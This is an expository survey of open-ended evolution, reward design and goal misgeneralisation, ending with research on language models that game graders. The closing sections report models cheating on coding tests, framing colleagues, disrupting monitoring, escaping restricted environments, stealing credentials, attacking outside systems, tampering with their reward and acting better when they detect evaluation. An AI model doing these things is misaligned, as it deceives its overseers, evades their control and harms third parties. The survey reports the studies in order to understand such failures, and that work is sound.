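No independent replication of RULE seems to have appeared yet. Bailey's (2024) preprint reported a similar pattern, but with one run per condition and some different settings. He suggests comparing RULE with other methods, such as fixed rewards for novelty, and applying it to simulated companies, with money in place of energy and bankruptcy in place of death.

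Agents that don't reproduce would need another way to pass on rewards. Bailey proposes that such an agent could replace itself with an updated copy whenever it had enough of some resource. A person would have to choose the resource and the amount. If a simulated company could replace itself whenever it held enough cash, a company that raised the cash by cheating its customers would adjust its rewards in favour of cheating.

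## Can selection work without a stated objective?

Bailey gave his Ents a reward to learn from but no fitness function. Other researchers have left out both or replaced them with something that doesn't describe a task.

### Programs that compete for computer time

In 1989, the physicist Norman Packard distinguished extrinsic from intrinsic adaptation. Adaptation is extrinsic if a designer's fitness function determines who reproduces, and intrinsic if reproduction depends only on what happens to individuals in their world. *Adaptation of Mutation Rates in a Simple Model of Evolution* (Bedau and Seymour, 1995) models intrinsic adaptation. A resource grows back at intervals, and agents survive and reproduce according to how much of it they find and how much their metabolism uses. No program ranks the agents, but the model's designers still had to choose how quickly the resource grows back.

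With a fixed fitness function, a population usually stops changing once it reaches the best score. Taylor's *Creativity in Evolution* explains why intrinsic selection can go on for longer. If individuals compete for a scarce resource, each one's success depends on its neighbours, which are also evolving, so there is no final score to reach.

Tierra is the best-known system of this kind, and its organisms are computer programs. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, argues that a simulator that copies the organisms must also contain a rule for selecting them, so they are "not free to invent their own fitness functions". He therefore wrote a self-copying program of 80 instructions and put it into a memory with room for 750 programs of that length. The programs take turns on simulated processors, and random errors produce variants. When the memory fills up, a routine called the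 reaper deletes programs, mostly oldest first, though programs that cause errors are deleted sooner.

No rule in Tierra favours short programs, but they have an advantage because they can copy themselves in fewer steps. Suppose copying one instruction takes 10 steps and every program gets the same number of steps. The original program, with 80 instructions, needs 800 steps to copy itself, while a variant with 40 instructions needs only 400. Starting from one of each, there will be two originals and four variants after each program has had 800 steps.

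A program can become shorter by losing its copying procedure and running a neighbour's instead. Some programs soon evolved to do this, and Ray calls them parasites. They can't reproduce without hosts, so their success depends on which other programs are around. Some hosts then evolved a defence, and Ray (1996) calls these hosts *hyper-parasites*. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's code, the hyper-parasite captures the parasite's processor and uses it together with its own to produce two offspring at once.

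Ray did not plan this in detail, but he designed the world to make evolution easy. Almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks it, so he invented a language with only 32 instructions and no numerical addresses. A program jumps by specifying a pattern, and the system looks for the nearest match in either direction. If a program has lost its own copying procedure, the nearest match for it may be in a neighbouring program. Ray also gave each program sole permission to write in its own block of memory, so a parasite can run its host's code without overwriting it.

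Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger that he had predefined little beyond the "physics and chemistry" of the programs' world, by which he meant the design of the computer. But that design determines much of what evolves. Taylor argues that parasites appeared because the language and the original program made them very easy to evolve. He considers most of Tierra's later innovations, such as more efficient code, to be of the same kind. The programs never evolved a new way of sensing their world or acting on it, as animals did with flight.

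Nicolas Bredeche and Jean-Marc Montanier applied implicit selection to simulated robots in 2010. Each robot broadcasts a copy of its controller's settings to any robot that comes near. After a fixed lifetime, every robot discards its own controller, picks one at random from those it has received, and mutates it. If a robot meets six others, and each of them collects three controllers in its lifetime, the first robot's controller will average $6 \times \tfrac13 = 2$ copies in the next generation, compared with 0.67 if it meets only two. Controllers therefore spread if they keep a robot working and bring it close to others. In the simulations, the population coped with sudden and potentially fatal changes to its environment.

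The two researchers still chose the range of the broadcast, the length of a life and the rule for picking a controller. These choices define what a controller must do to spread, which might not be what the robots' owner wants. If the robots could all survive in one corner of a building, controllers that gathered them there would spread very well, even if the owner had hoped the robots would explore the rest.

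### Selecting whatever is new

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley kept the explicit score but removed the goal from it. In their method, novelty search, an individual scores well if it behaves differently from those before it. The designer chooses how to describe behaviour, for instance by the place where a robot stops. The score is the average distance $d$ to the $k$ most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of past ones:

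$$\text{novelty}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(x, x_i)$$

With $k = 2$, a robot whose nearest predecessors stopped 1 metre and 3 metres away scores 2. A robot that stops where many others have stopped scores almost zero. The archive prevents the population from going back and forth between the same few behaviours.

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search in mazes where the direct route towards the goal leads into a dead end. If fitness is closeness to the goal, robots that drive into the dead end score well, and selection removes those that start on the long way round. Under novelty search, once many robots have stopped in the dead end, stopping there is no longer novel, so selection favours robots that go elsewhere. In the harder of two mazes, evolution with the closeness measure found the goal in 3 of 40 runs, and novelty search found it in 39.

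Selecting for novelty works in the maze because there are few places to stop and the goal is one of them. On an open plain, robots could keep counting as novel by driving further away. The description of behaviour also matters. A description that contains only the final position treats two robots as identical if one walks to a place and the other rolls there, while one that contains every joint angle lets a robot count as new forever by holding its legs in slightly different ways.

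Meier and Mujika, in *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions*, report the same difficulty with methods that train agents to learn distinguishable skills. An agent with many sensors can make its skills distinguishable by varying a few readings and ignoring the rest of its environment, so researchers had chosen by hand which readings counted.

Meier and Mujika instead train a chain of reward functions, each a neural network. An agent learns to earn the current reward. The program then records the states that the agent reaches, lets it act at random for a while, and records where it ends up. The next reward function is low for every state that this agent or an earlier one reached before acting at random, and high for the new states reached afterward. If a forager in a corridor has learned to reach the third cell, and random steps take it to the fourth and fifth, the next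 reward function is high for those two cells.

In a 32-by-32 maze with a zone that can send agents back to the start, random movement would need about $7 \times 10^{27}$ attempts on average to reach the far corner. The chain of agents reached it after roughly 40 reward functions. The later rewards were too hard to learn from scratch, so each agent had to reuse parts of what the previous one had learned. The same method taught a simulated two-legged robot to run on one leg and a cheetah-like one to do front flips, although nobody had specified either skill.

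The method doesn't need a hand-picked description of behaviour, but each reward still depends only on what the network receives as input. Meier and Mujika accept that this input has to be chosen appropriately. "Just beyond" here means whatever a short burst of random actions can reach.

### Inventing new challenges

Novelty search looks for new behaviour in a fixed world, where there may eventually be none left to find. Enhanced POET (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) also evolves the world. It keeps a population of obstacle courses, each paired with a neural network that controls a two-legged walker. From time to time, it mutates courses whose walkers are doing well. It discards new courses that are too easy or too hard for the existing walkers, and adds the most novel of the rest. It also tests walkers on each other's courses. If one does clearly better than a course's current walker,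 a copy of it takes over that course.

The original POET measured novelty with features that its designers had listed, such as the height of stumps and the width of gaps. Wang and colleagues replaced this list with a comparison of how courses rank the walkers. Suppose three walkers finish in the order A, B, C on flat ground, which gives them normalised ranks of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. On a gentle slope the order is the same, so the distance between the two courses is zero. On a course with tall stumps, C comes first because it walks with one leg raised, and A comes last. The distance from flat ground is then

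$$\sqrt{(0.5+0.5)^2 + 0^2 + (-0.5-0.5)^2} \approx 1.41$$

so the stumps count as a new challenge. Before ranking, the program cuts off very low and very high scores, because differences between walkers that all fail or all succeed are of little interest. On the old type of course, this measure took about 82% more computation than the hand-made one to produce the same variety. But it works for any kind of course, so Wang and colleagues could let evolving networks draw the ground in any shape. The original POET had run out of new challenges after about 20,000 rounds, while the enhanced version was still finding and solving them after 60,000.

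Wang and colleagues also tested whether walkers could learn the same courses directly. From each of five runs, they took one course that POET had solved early, one from the middle and one from near the end. With the same amount of computation, two standard learning algorithms could solve early courses but none of the late ones. Raising the ground from flat to its full height in small steps didn't close the gap either. This is good evidence that the detours through other courses helped. It doesn't show that POET could solve a difficult course that somebody else had chosen, because POET had already solved all the test courses.

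The courses have no stated goal, but the walkers do. At each step, a walker earns

$$r = 130\,\Delta x - 5\,\Delta(\text{hull angle}) - 0.00035\,(\text{torque})$$

where $\Delta x$ is the distance it moves forward, and a fall costs 100 points. A course counts as solved if the walker reaches the end with at least 230 points. Enhanced POET therefore invents new places to walk, but never anything to do other than walk. Wang and colleagues expect even their flexible courses to run out eventually, since there are only so many shapes of ground that the walker can physically cross.

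### Asking a model what is interesting

A program that generates its own tasks can easily produce an endless series of dull ones. For example, an agent that has learned to collect two pieces of wood could go on to three, four and five, each technically a new task. In 2023, Jenny Zhang and colleagues addressed this in OMNI by using a large language model to select interesting tasks, given those the agent could already do. They trained the agent on the selected tasks on which it was making progress. OMNI-EPIC, a 2024 successor, uses the language model to write the code for new environments, including their rewards.

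ASAL, which Akarsh Kumar and colleagues published in 2024, applies a similar idea to artificial life, so that researchers don't have to define what counts as a lifelike pattern. A model trained on images and captions turns pictures of a simulation into lists of numbers. Researchers can then use these numbers to search for simulations whose pictures match a written description, keep changing in new ways over time, or differ as much as possible from those of other simulations.

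In these systems, a model's judgements replace the objective. OMNI's model was trained on human writing, so its judgements of what is interesting depend on what people have written about. ASAL's model receives only images, so two simulations that look alike count as alike even if they work differently. The researchers still choose the model and write the questions, and an odd judgement is harder to find in a large neural network than in a list of features.

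### A population of reward functions

*Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) evolves the objectives themselves. Each member of the population consists of a reward function, written as a short program, and a policy trained on it. Every policy is scored under every reward, and a reward survives if its own policy does better on it than any other policy in the population and better than random behaviour. Unlike systems that search for a reward for a given task, *Habitats* has no outer metric for success at a task.

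A made-up population of three shows how this works. The policies arrange cards in a row, and each column contains the scores under one reward:

| | Ascending order | Three of a kind | Ascending with equal gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on ascending order | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Policy trained on three of a kind | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Policy trained on equal gaps | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| Random behaviour | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

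The reward for ascending order dies out because the policy trained on it scores only 8, while the policy trained on equal gaps scores 9. The other two rewards survive. A reward that gave every policy the same score would also die out, since the policy trained on it could not beat random behaviour. The rule selects for objectives that are learnable and distinct, so even a pointless reward can survive if an agent can learn it and no other policy is good at it.

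A language model replaces random mutation and has two roles, Planner and Mutator. The Planner receives the survivors, the table of scores and two summary measures, and specifies how many new rewards to create, from which parents and with what changes. The Mutator turns each instruction into code. New policies start from scratch, while surviving ones stay unchanged.

In one run, a policy trained on a reward called *The Composite Arithmetic Solver* beat the specialists on four simpler rewards, including one for ascending order, and the population's range of behaviour narrowed. The Planner then proposed rewards that combined patterns with prime, even or divisible numbers, and the variety returned.

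### How much variety did it produce?

Bolouri and colleagues ran Habitats three times in each of four simulated worlds: a card table with three slots and a one-card hand, a pole on a moving cart, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged cheetah. They compared Habitats with a version without the Planner, in which survivors went straight to the Mutator, and with one that also ignored the parents and wrote each new reward independently. All three versions used the same survival rule.

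To measure diversity, they compared the policies' scores across all the rewards in the population. The measure is 0 if all policies score in the same proportions, and 1 if each scores only where the others get nothing. The final populations had these averages:

| World | Habitats | Without Planner | Without Planner or parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card table | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Cart and pole | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
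| Hopper | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Cheetah | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

On average, Habitats was 1.8 times as diverse as the version without the Planner and 2.5 times as diverse as the one without either. It also had the highest diversity in longer runs. But each method's policies were tested on the rewards that method had generated, so the three columns aren't quite comparable. The Planner could also set the number of rewards, so population sizes differed and Habitats may have used more computation.

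A bigger problem is that the Planner had access to the diversity measure. Under its instructions, a value below 0.3 risks stagnation, and it should propose radical changes when diversity is low and the policies are otherwise doing well. The versions without the Planner had no such target. Habitats has an objective for the population, though not for any individual agent, and Bolouri and colleagues use the same measure to report its success.

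The prompts also contain ideas for objectives. Both roles receive a description of the cheetah's world that lists "running backward" among its examples. Yet Bolouri and colleagues present their main example, a cheetah that learned to gallop backwards, as a behaviour that evolved without a target. Other objectives went beyond the suggestions. In the cart world, the prompt mentions balancing and swinging the pole, but one evolved reward was for driving at a steady speed with the pole hanging straight down.

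The choice of language model also seems to matter. At the card table, runs with Gemini 4 Argon reached a final diversity of 0.80, 62% higher than with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 110% higher than with the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. These percentages put Gemini 3.5 Flash, Habitats' usual model, at about 0.49, but a separate set of three runs of the same length with that model ended at 0.61. Because results vary this much between runs, the ranking of the models is uncertain.

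### Ten tasks that evolution had not seen

Diverse policies might be useful as a stock of skills for later tasks. To test this at the card table, Bolouri and colleagues fixed ten tasks before evolution began and kept them out of the prompts. From each final population they drew 15 policies at random and froze them. A new agent then learned which of the 15 to use at each step. They compared it with a policy that had learned the task from scratch for 20,000 episodes. The table shows the share of tasks on which the new agent did better, with ties counting as half:

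| Episodes of training on the task | Habitats | Without Planner | Without Planner or parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| 5,000 | 46.7% | 48.3% | 36.7% |
| 10,000 | 61.7% | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| 20,000 | 61.7% | 56.7% | 46.7% |

With Habitats' policies, the agent needed half the training time to overtake a policy trained from scratch. Its lead over the version without the Planner was at most about eight percentage points. On five of the tasks, it ended with the same average score as the policy trained from scratch.

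The comparison leaves out the episodes used to evolve the policies. Training the 15 frozen policies alone took 300,000 episodes. If each new task then needs 10,000 episodes instead of 20,000, it takes 30 tasks to save as many episodes as that training used, and more if the count includes policies that died out.

The tasks also closely matched the rewards that Habitats had evolved. They included sorting cards in ascending order, collecting three of a kind and placing two equal cards around a different one. The prompt for the card table had suggested arranging cards in patterns and matching values, so the overlap isn't surprising. A harder test would use tasks that the prompt doesn't suggest.

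Even with a good stock of skills, the agent still needed an objective. It learned each of the ten tasks from a reward function that the researchers, not evolution, provided.

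## Does fixing the reward fix what the agent pursues?

Even if a reward function expresses a task perfectly, an agent that earns high reward in training may have learned to pursue something else that always came with the reward. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical agent rewarded for reaching a door in a maze where every door is red. An agent that looks for doors and one that looks for red things would behave identically there and earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, only the first would still go to the door.

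Hubinger and colleagues are mainly concerned with trained networks that do some searching of their own, by comparing possible plans and choosing the one that scores best on an internal objective. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to raise the designer's objective $O_{\text{base}}$, while the network chooses its policy $\pi$ by its internal objective $O_{\text{mesa}}$:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\,[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)] \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\,[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)]$$

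A trained network's internal objective is judged only by the behaviour it leads to, as were the rewards in the search by Singh and colleagues. They could read the winning reward, but nobody writes the network's internal objective, and it is hard to find among the parameters. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "inner alignment" for the problem of making this objective match the designer's. Outer alignment is the problem of writing the right objective for the designer to use.

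Hubinger and colleagues expect training to favour proxies partly because proxies save computation. A child who cared only about having descendants would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain can skip that calculation. This is close to the economists' explanation of inherited tastes. But the proxy is a risk for a designer because it may stop matching the objective when circumstances change. People value food, company and sex, which used to lead to descendants more reliably than they do now, and some people decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this comparison with evolution as an illustration and don't expect it to "live up to intense scrutiny".

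### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced such a mismatch with *CoinRun*, a video game that generates its own levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which also ends the level. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the coin was instead put in a random place that the agent could reach, the agent still got past the obstacles to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

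*CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 levels and 200 million training steps. When the coin moved, the agent still got it in 59.13% of levels, compared with a baseline of 55.50% for getting it in passing. The trained agent may have gained the other 3.63 points only by learning to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

Langosco and colleagues also tested the agent's value function on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Experience tends to correct wrong value estimates, but in training the agent had never reached the end of a level without finding a coin there.

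They then let the agent walk through the end wall. The value estimates were highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed them would have stayed there. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The policy had learned to go right rather than to seek the places with the highest value estimates, although the policy and the value function had learned from the same correct reward.

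This failure, known as goal misgeneralisation, differs from specification gaming. The boat that circled in the lagoon scored highly on a badly chosen reward, whereas the coin agent scored poorly on the reward it was trained on. The designer could have found the fault by noticing that the training levels never separated the coin from the end of the level, but not by rereading the reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar ambiguity.

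More varied training helped. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it much more reliably. Shah and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere. But in a maze with cheese near the upper right corner, the agent kept using the location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

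The designer also has to know what to vary. In another maze, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line. Langosco and colleagues then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward fitted both colour and shape, so whether this choice was wrong depends on which one the designer cared about. In a third game, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

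These are small networks in games that the researchers modified to produce the failure. Langosco and colleagues point out that they haven't shown that any of the agents search over plans in the way Hubinger and colleagues describe. The coin agent may simply have had a habit of going right, which would still be enough to produce competent behaviour with the wrong result.

### What a reward does to a policy

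Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that designers shouldn't expect agents to pursue reward in the first place. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with a policy-gradient method, which changes the policy directly. The simplest method of this kind, REINFORCE, updates the policy's parameters after an action $a$ in state $s$ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

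where $r$ is the reward that followed and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose a policy has one parameter, starts with a 50% chance of going right, and goes right with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. If it goes right and gets the coin, then with $\alpha = 0.01$ the parameter rises by $0.01 \times 10 \times 0.5 = 0.05$, and the chance of going right rises to about 51.2%. The reward only sets the size of the change. In a large network, the update strengthens whatever led to the action, which may have nothing to do with reward.

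In Turner's example, a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot has been recognising and picking up rubbish when the reward arrives, so training strengthens those tendencies. If the robot later learns that the button controls its training, it still has no habit of trying to get the button pressed. If it has come to care about clearing up rubbish, it also has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to care about something else.

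Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes with reward, such as reaching red objects when the goal is the only red thing in sight. Hubinger and colleagues would agree, but they treat the gap between the reward and the agent's goal as a failure to prevent, while Turner sees it as the normal result of training and thinks it can be good. He advises designers to ask what tendencies a given reward will build up in a given agent, instead of looking for a reward that would be safe to maximise. This advice is closer to how Singh and colleagues chose rewards than to the reward hypothesis, but it requires designers to predict how a network will generalise, which they can't yet do reliably.

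Turner later limited the essay's argument to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world. A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* points out that the search in systems like AlphaGo maximises reward directly. Turner also acknowledged two complications that matter for today's language models. If an agent trains on many tasks, thinking about reward may help with all of them, so training may strengthen this habit more than any skill that helps with only one. And an agent that starts as a pretrained language model already has many concepts before its first reward, but Turner hadn't yet analysed that case.

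### Which part of human history is like training?

Turner and Hubinger and colleagues both use human evolution as an example of selection for one thing producing a creature that pursues others. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, which rejects the comparison, sets out the usual argument in three steps. Evolution is like the loss function in machine learning, people don't want to minimise that loss, and so AI systems won't want to minimise theirs. The conclusion doesn't follow from a single case. One case is enough, however, to refute the claim that selection always produces agents that pursue what they were selected for. Whether evolution tells us anything more depends on which timescale corresponds to a training run:

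| | What a training run corresponds to | What follows if this is right |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | Evolution, with a human life as the trained system in use | A correct objective can produce an agent with other goals, which may show only in new conditions |
| Pope | Learning within one lifetime | People's neglect of genetic fitness is no evidence about what training will produce |
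| Byrnes | Learning within one lifetime, under innate rewards that engineers now write | Designers should look at how people's goals develop from their innate rewards |

Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) responds to the idea that AI systems will suddenly become far more capable while methods for keeping them safe fail. He argues that evolution sets up a learning process and its rewards but doesn't adjust them during a lifetime. Even at two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years, while selection makes one small change per generation. None of the brain's updates uses genetic fitness as its standard, whereas in ordinary AI training the designer's objective shapes the system's behaviour at every update.

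Pope also objects to treating modern people as ancestral humans in a new environment. People born today learn from the modern world from the start, so in his terms ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs. Similarly, if someone trained a new agent from scratch on levels with coins in the middle and it behaved differently from the first agent, nobody would say that the first had misgeneralised.

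This is a good reason not to expect a gap as large as the one between human goals and fitness. But Pope goes further and says that if evolution's mechanism doesn't apply, there is no reason to refer to evolution when forecasting the pace of AI development. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution provides no evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most comparisons. Pope's objection is also weaker for automated reward searches, because the mechanism applies there too, with each agent learning only from the selected reward.

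Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, compares the human genome to the code that engineers write, a lifetime of learning to training, and an adult to the trained agent. He expects engineers to keep designing learning algorithms by hand, because automated search suits programs that are complicated but quick to run, such as image classifiers, whereas learning algorithms rest on fairly simple principles and take a long time to test. Engineers would then add a reward function, starting with whatever was easy and obvious. On this view, the reward function is like the taste for sweetness that evolution gave animals, and what the learner does with it can surprise the engineers. Byrnes expects very difficult inner alignment problems whether this comparison or the evolution analogy is right.

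The coin experiment supports that expectation without relying on evidence from biology. Researchers trained the agent once on the designer's own objective, then tested it in new conditions without changing its network. Pope's argument therefore removes one reason to worry about learned goals, but not the reason this experiment gives. He expects current alignment techniques to keep working as models improve, and wants forecasts to rest on evidence from AI systems themselves. Researchers have since collected a lot of such evidence.

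### Models that side with the grader

A grader is the program or model that supplies a language model's reward in training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, asked how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader wants. They took two copies of a model and trained them on invented articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader rewards a certain feature $f$ of computer code, while the model's developer prefers the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use the feature:

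$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{developer wants } f)$$

If the first copy used the feature in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer instead would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on. The gaps stayed small when the documents set the developer against the user or a fictional law, with no grader involved. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended far more on what the grader seemed to reward. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool.

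They checked the measure on an open model that the safety research organisation Redwood Research had trained to game its rewards. The trained model's average gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

These results count against a simple reading of Turner's essay, in which reward shapes a model but never becomes its goal. They don't settle whether the models pursue the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, because the measure can't distinguish the two. The o3 checkpoints also lacked the safety training that a released model would have.

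### When learned cheating spreads

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or through extra training documents, and then trained it by reinforcement learning in real programming environments where the tricks worked. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, forbidding the tricks in the training instructions made the wider misbehaviour worse. Telling the model during training that such cheating is acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, reduced the misbehaviour.

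Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. Their programming tasks allowed three tricks, such as ending the program with a success signal before the tests could run. In one version, they trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents that described the tricks, and then by reinforcement without mentioning them. Two of the four models learned to cheat. These are the shares of misaligned responses in two runs of each:

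| Model and run | Framing a colleague | Disrupting monitoring | Questions about alignment | Questions from an earlier study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 65% | 4% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 7B, second | 39% | 10% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 25% | 9% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 15% | 15% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

Most of the effect comes from a single test. Golechha and colleagues also trained models on the same tasks with the tricks disabled. Compared with those models, the increase in overall misalignment was significant for Olmo 32B but less clear for Olmo 7B, because the 7B model trained without the tricks had also drifted towards misbehaviour. For Olmo 32B and one of the other models, the documents raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning, which the Anthropic study had not found. So learning to cheat can lead to other misbehaviour, but how much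 depends on the model and the training.

Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model that does bad things comes to represent itself as a bad model. That would explain why permission helps, since cheating with permission is no sign of bad character. But their test of inoculation gave unclear results. They trained Olmo 7B with six instructions, ranging from requests to cheat to warnings that cheating is misaligned. It learned to cheat under all of them, and it framed a colleague and disrupted monitoring most often with the permissive ones. The training included a penalty for moving away from the original model, and they later found less misbehaviour to reduce in that setting.

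Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 environments they knew were open to cheating. Anthropic had used these environments to train real models. In simulated security tests, the trained model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. The checkpoint that training started from never made an unauthorised attack.

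The model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and no reward to gain from misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. It therefore seems to have learned to get reward on the current task by any means, rather than to behave badly in general. This fits the results of Højmark and colleagues better than it fits the idea of a bad character. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that cheating in training plausibly contributed to incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke into outside systems during security tests.

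Removing opportunities to cheat, the obvious remedy, gets harder as models get better at finding them. Anthropic acknowledges in *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* that its checks before release gave no warning of such severe misalignment. It has since added tests aimed at this behaviour, including a security exercise with no permitted solution.

A model that does what it predicts graders will reward may also behave well whenever it detects a test. Golechha and colleagues found weak evidence of this. Telling a cheating model that it was being evaluated reduced its misbehaviour more than telling it to act ethically, although the differences were small and they tried this on only two models.
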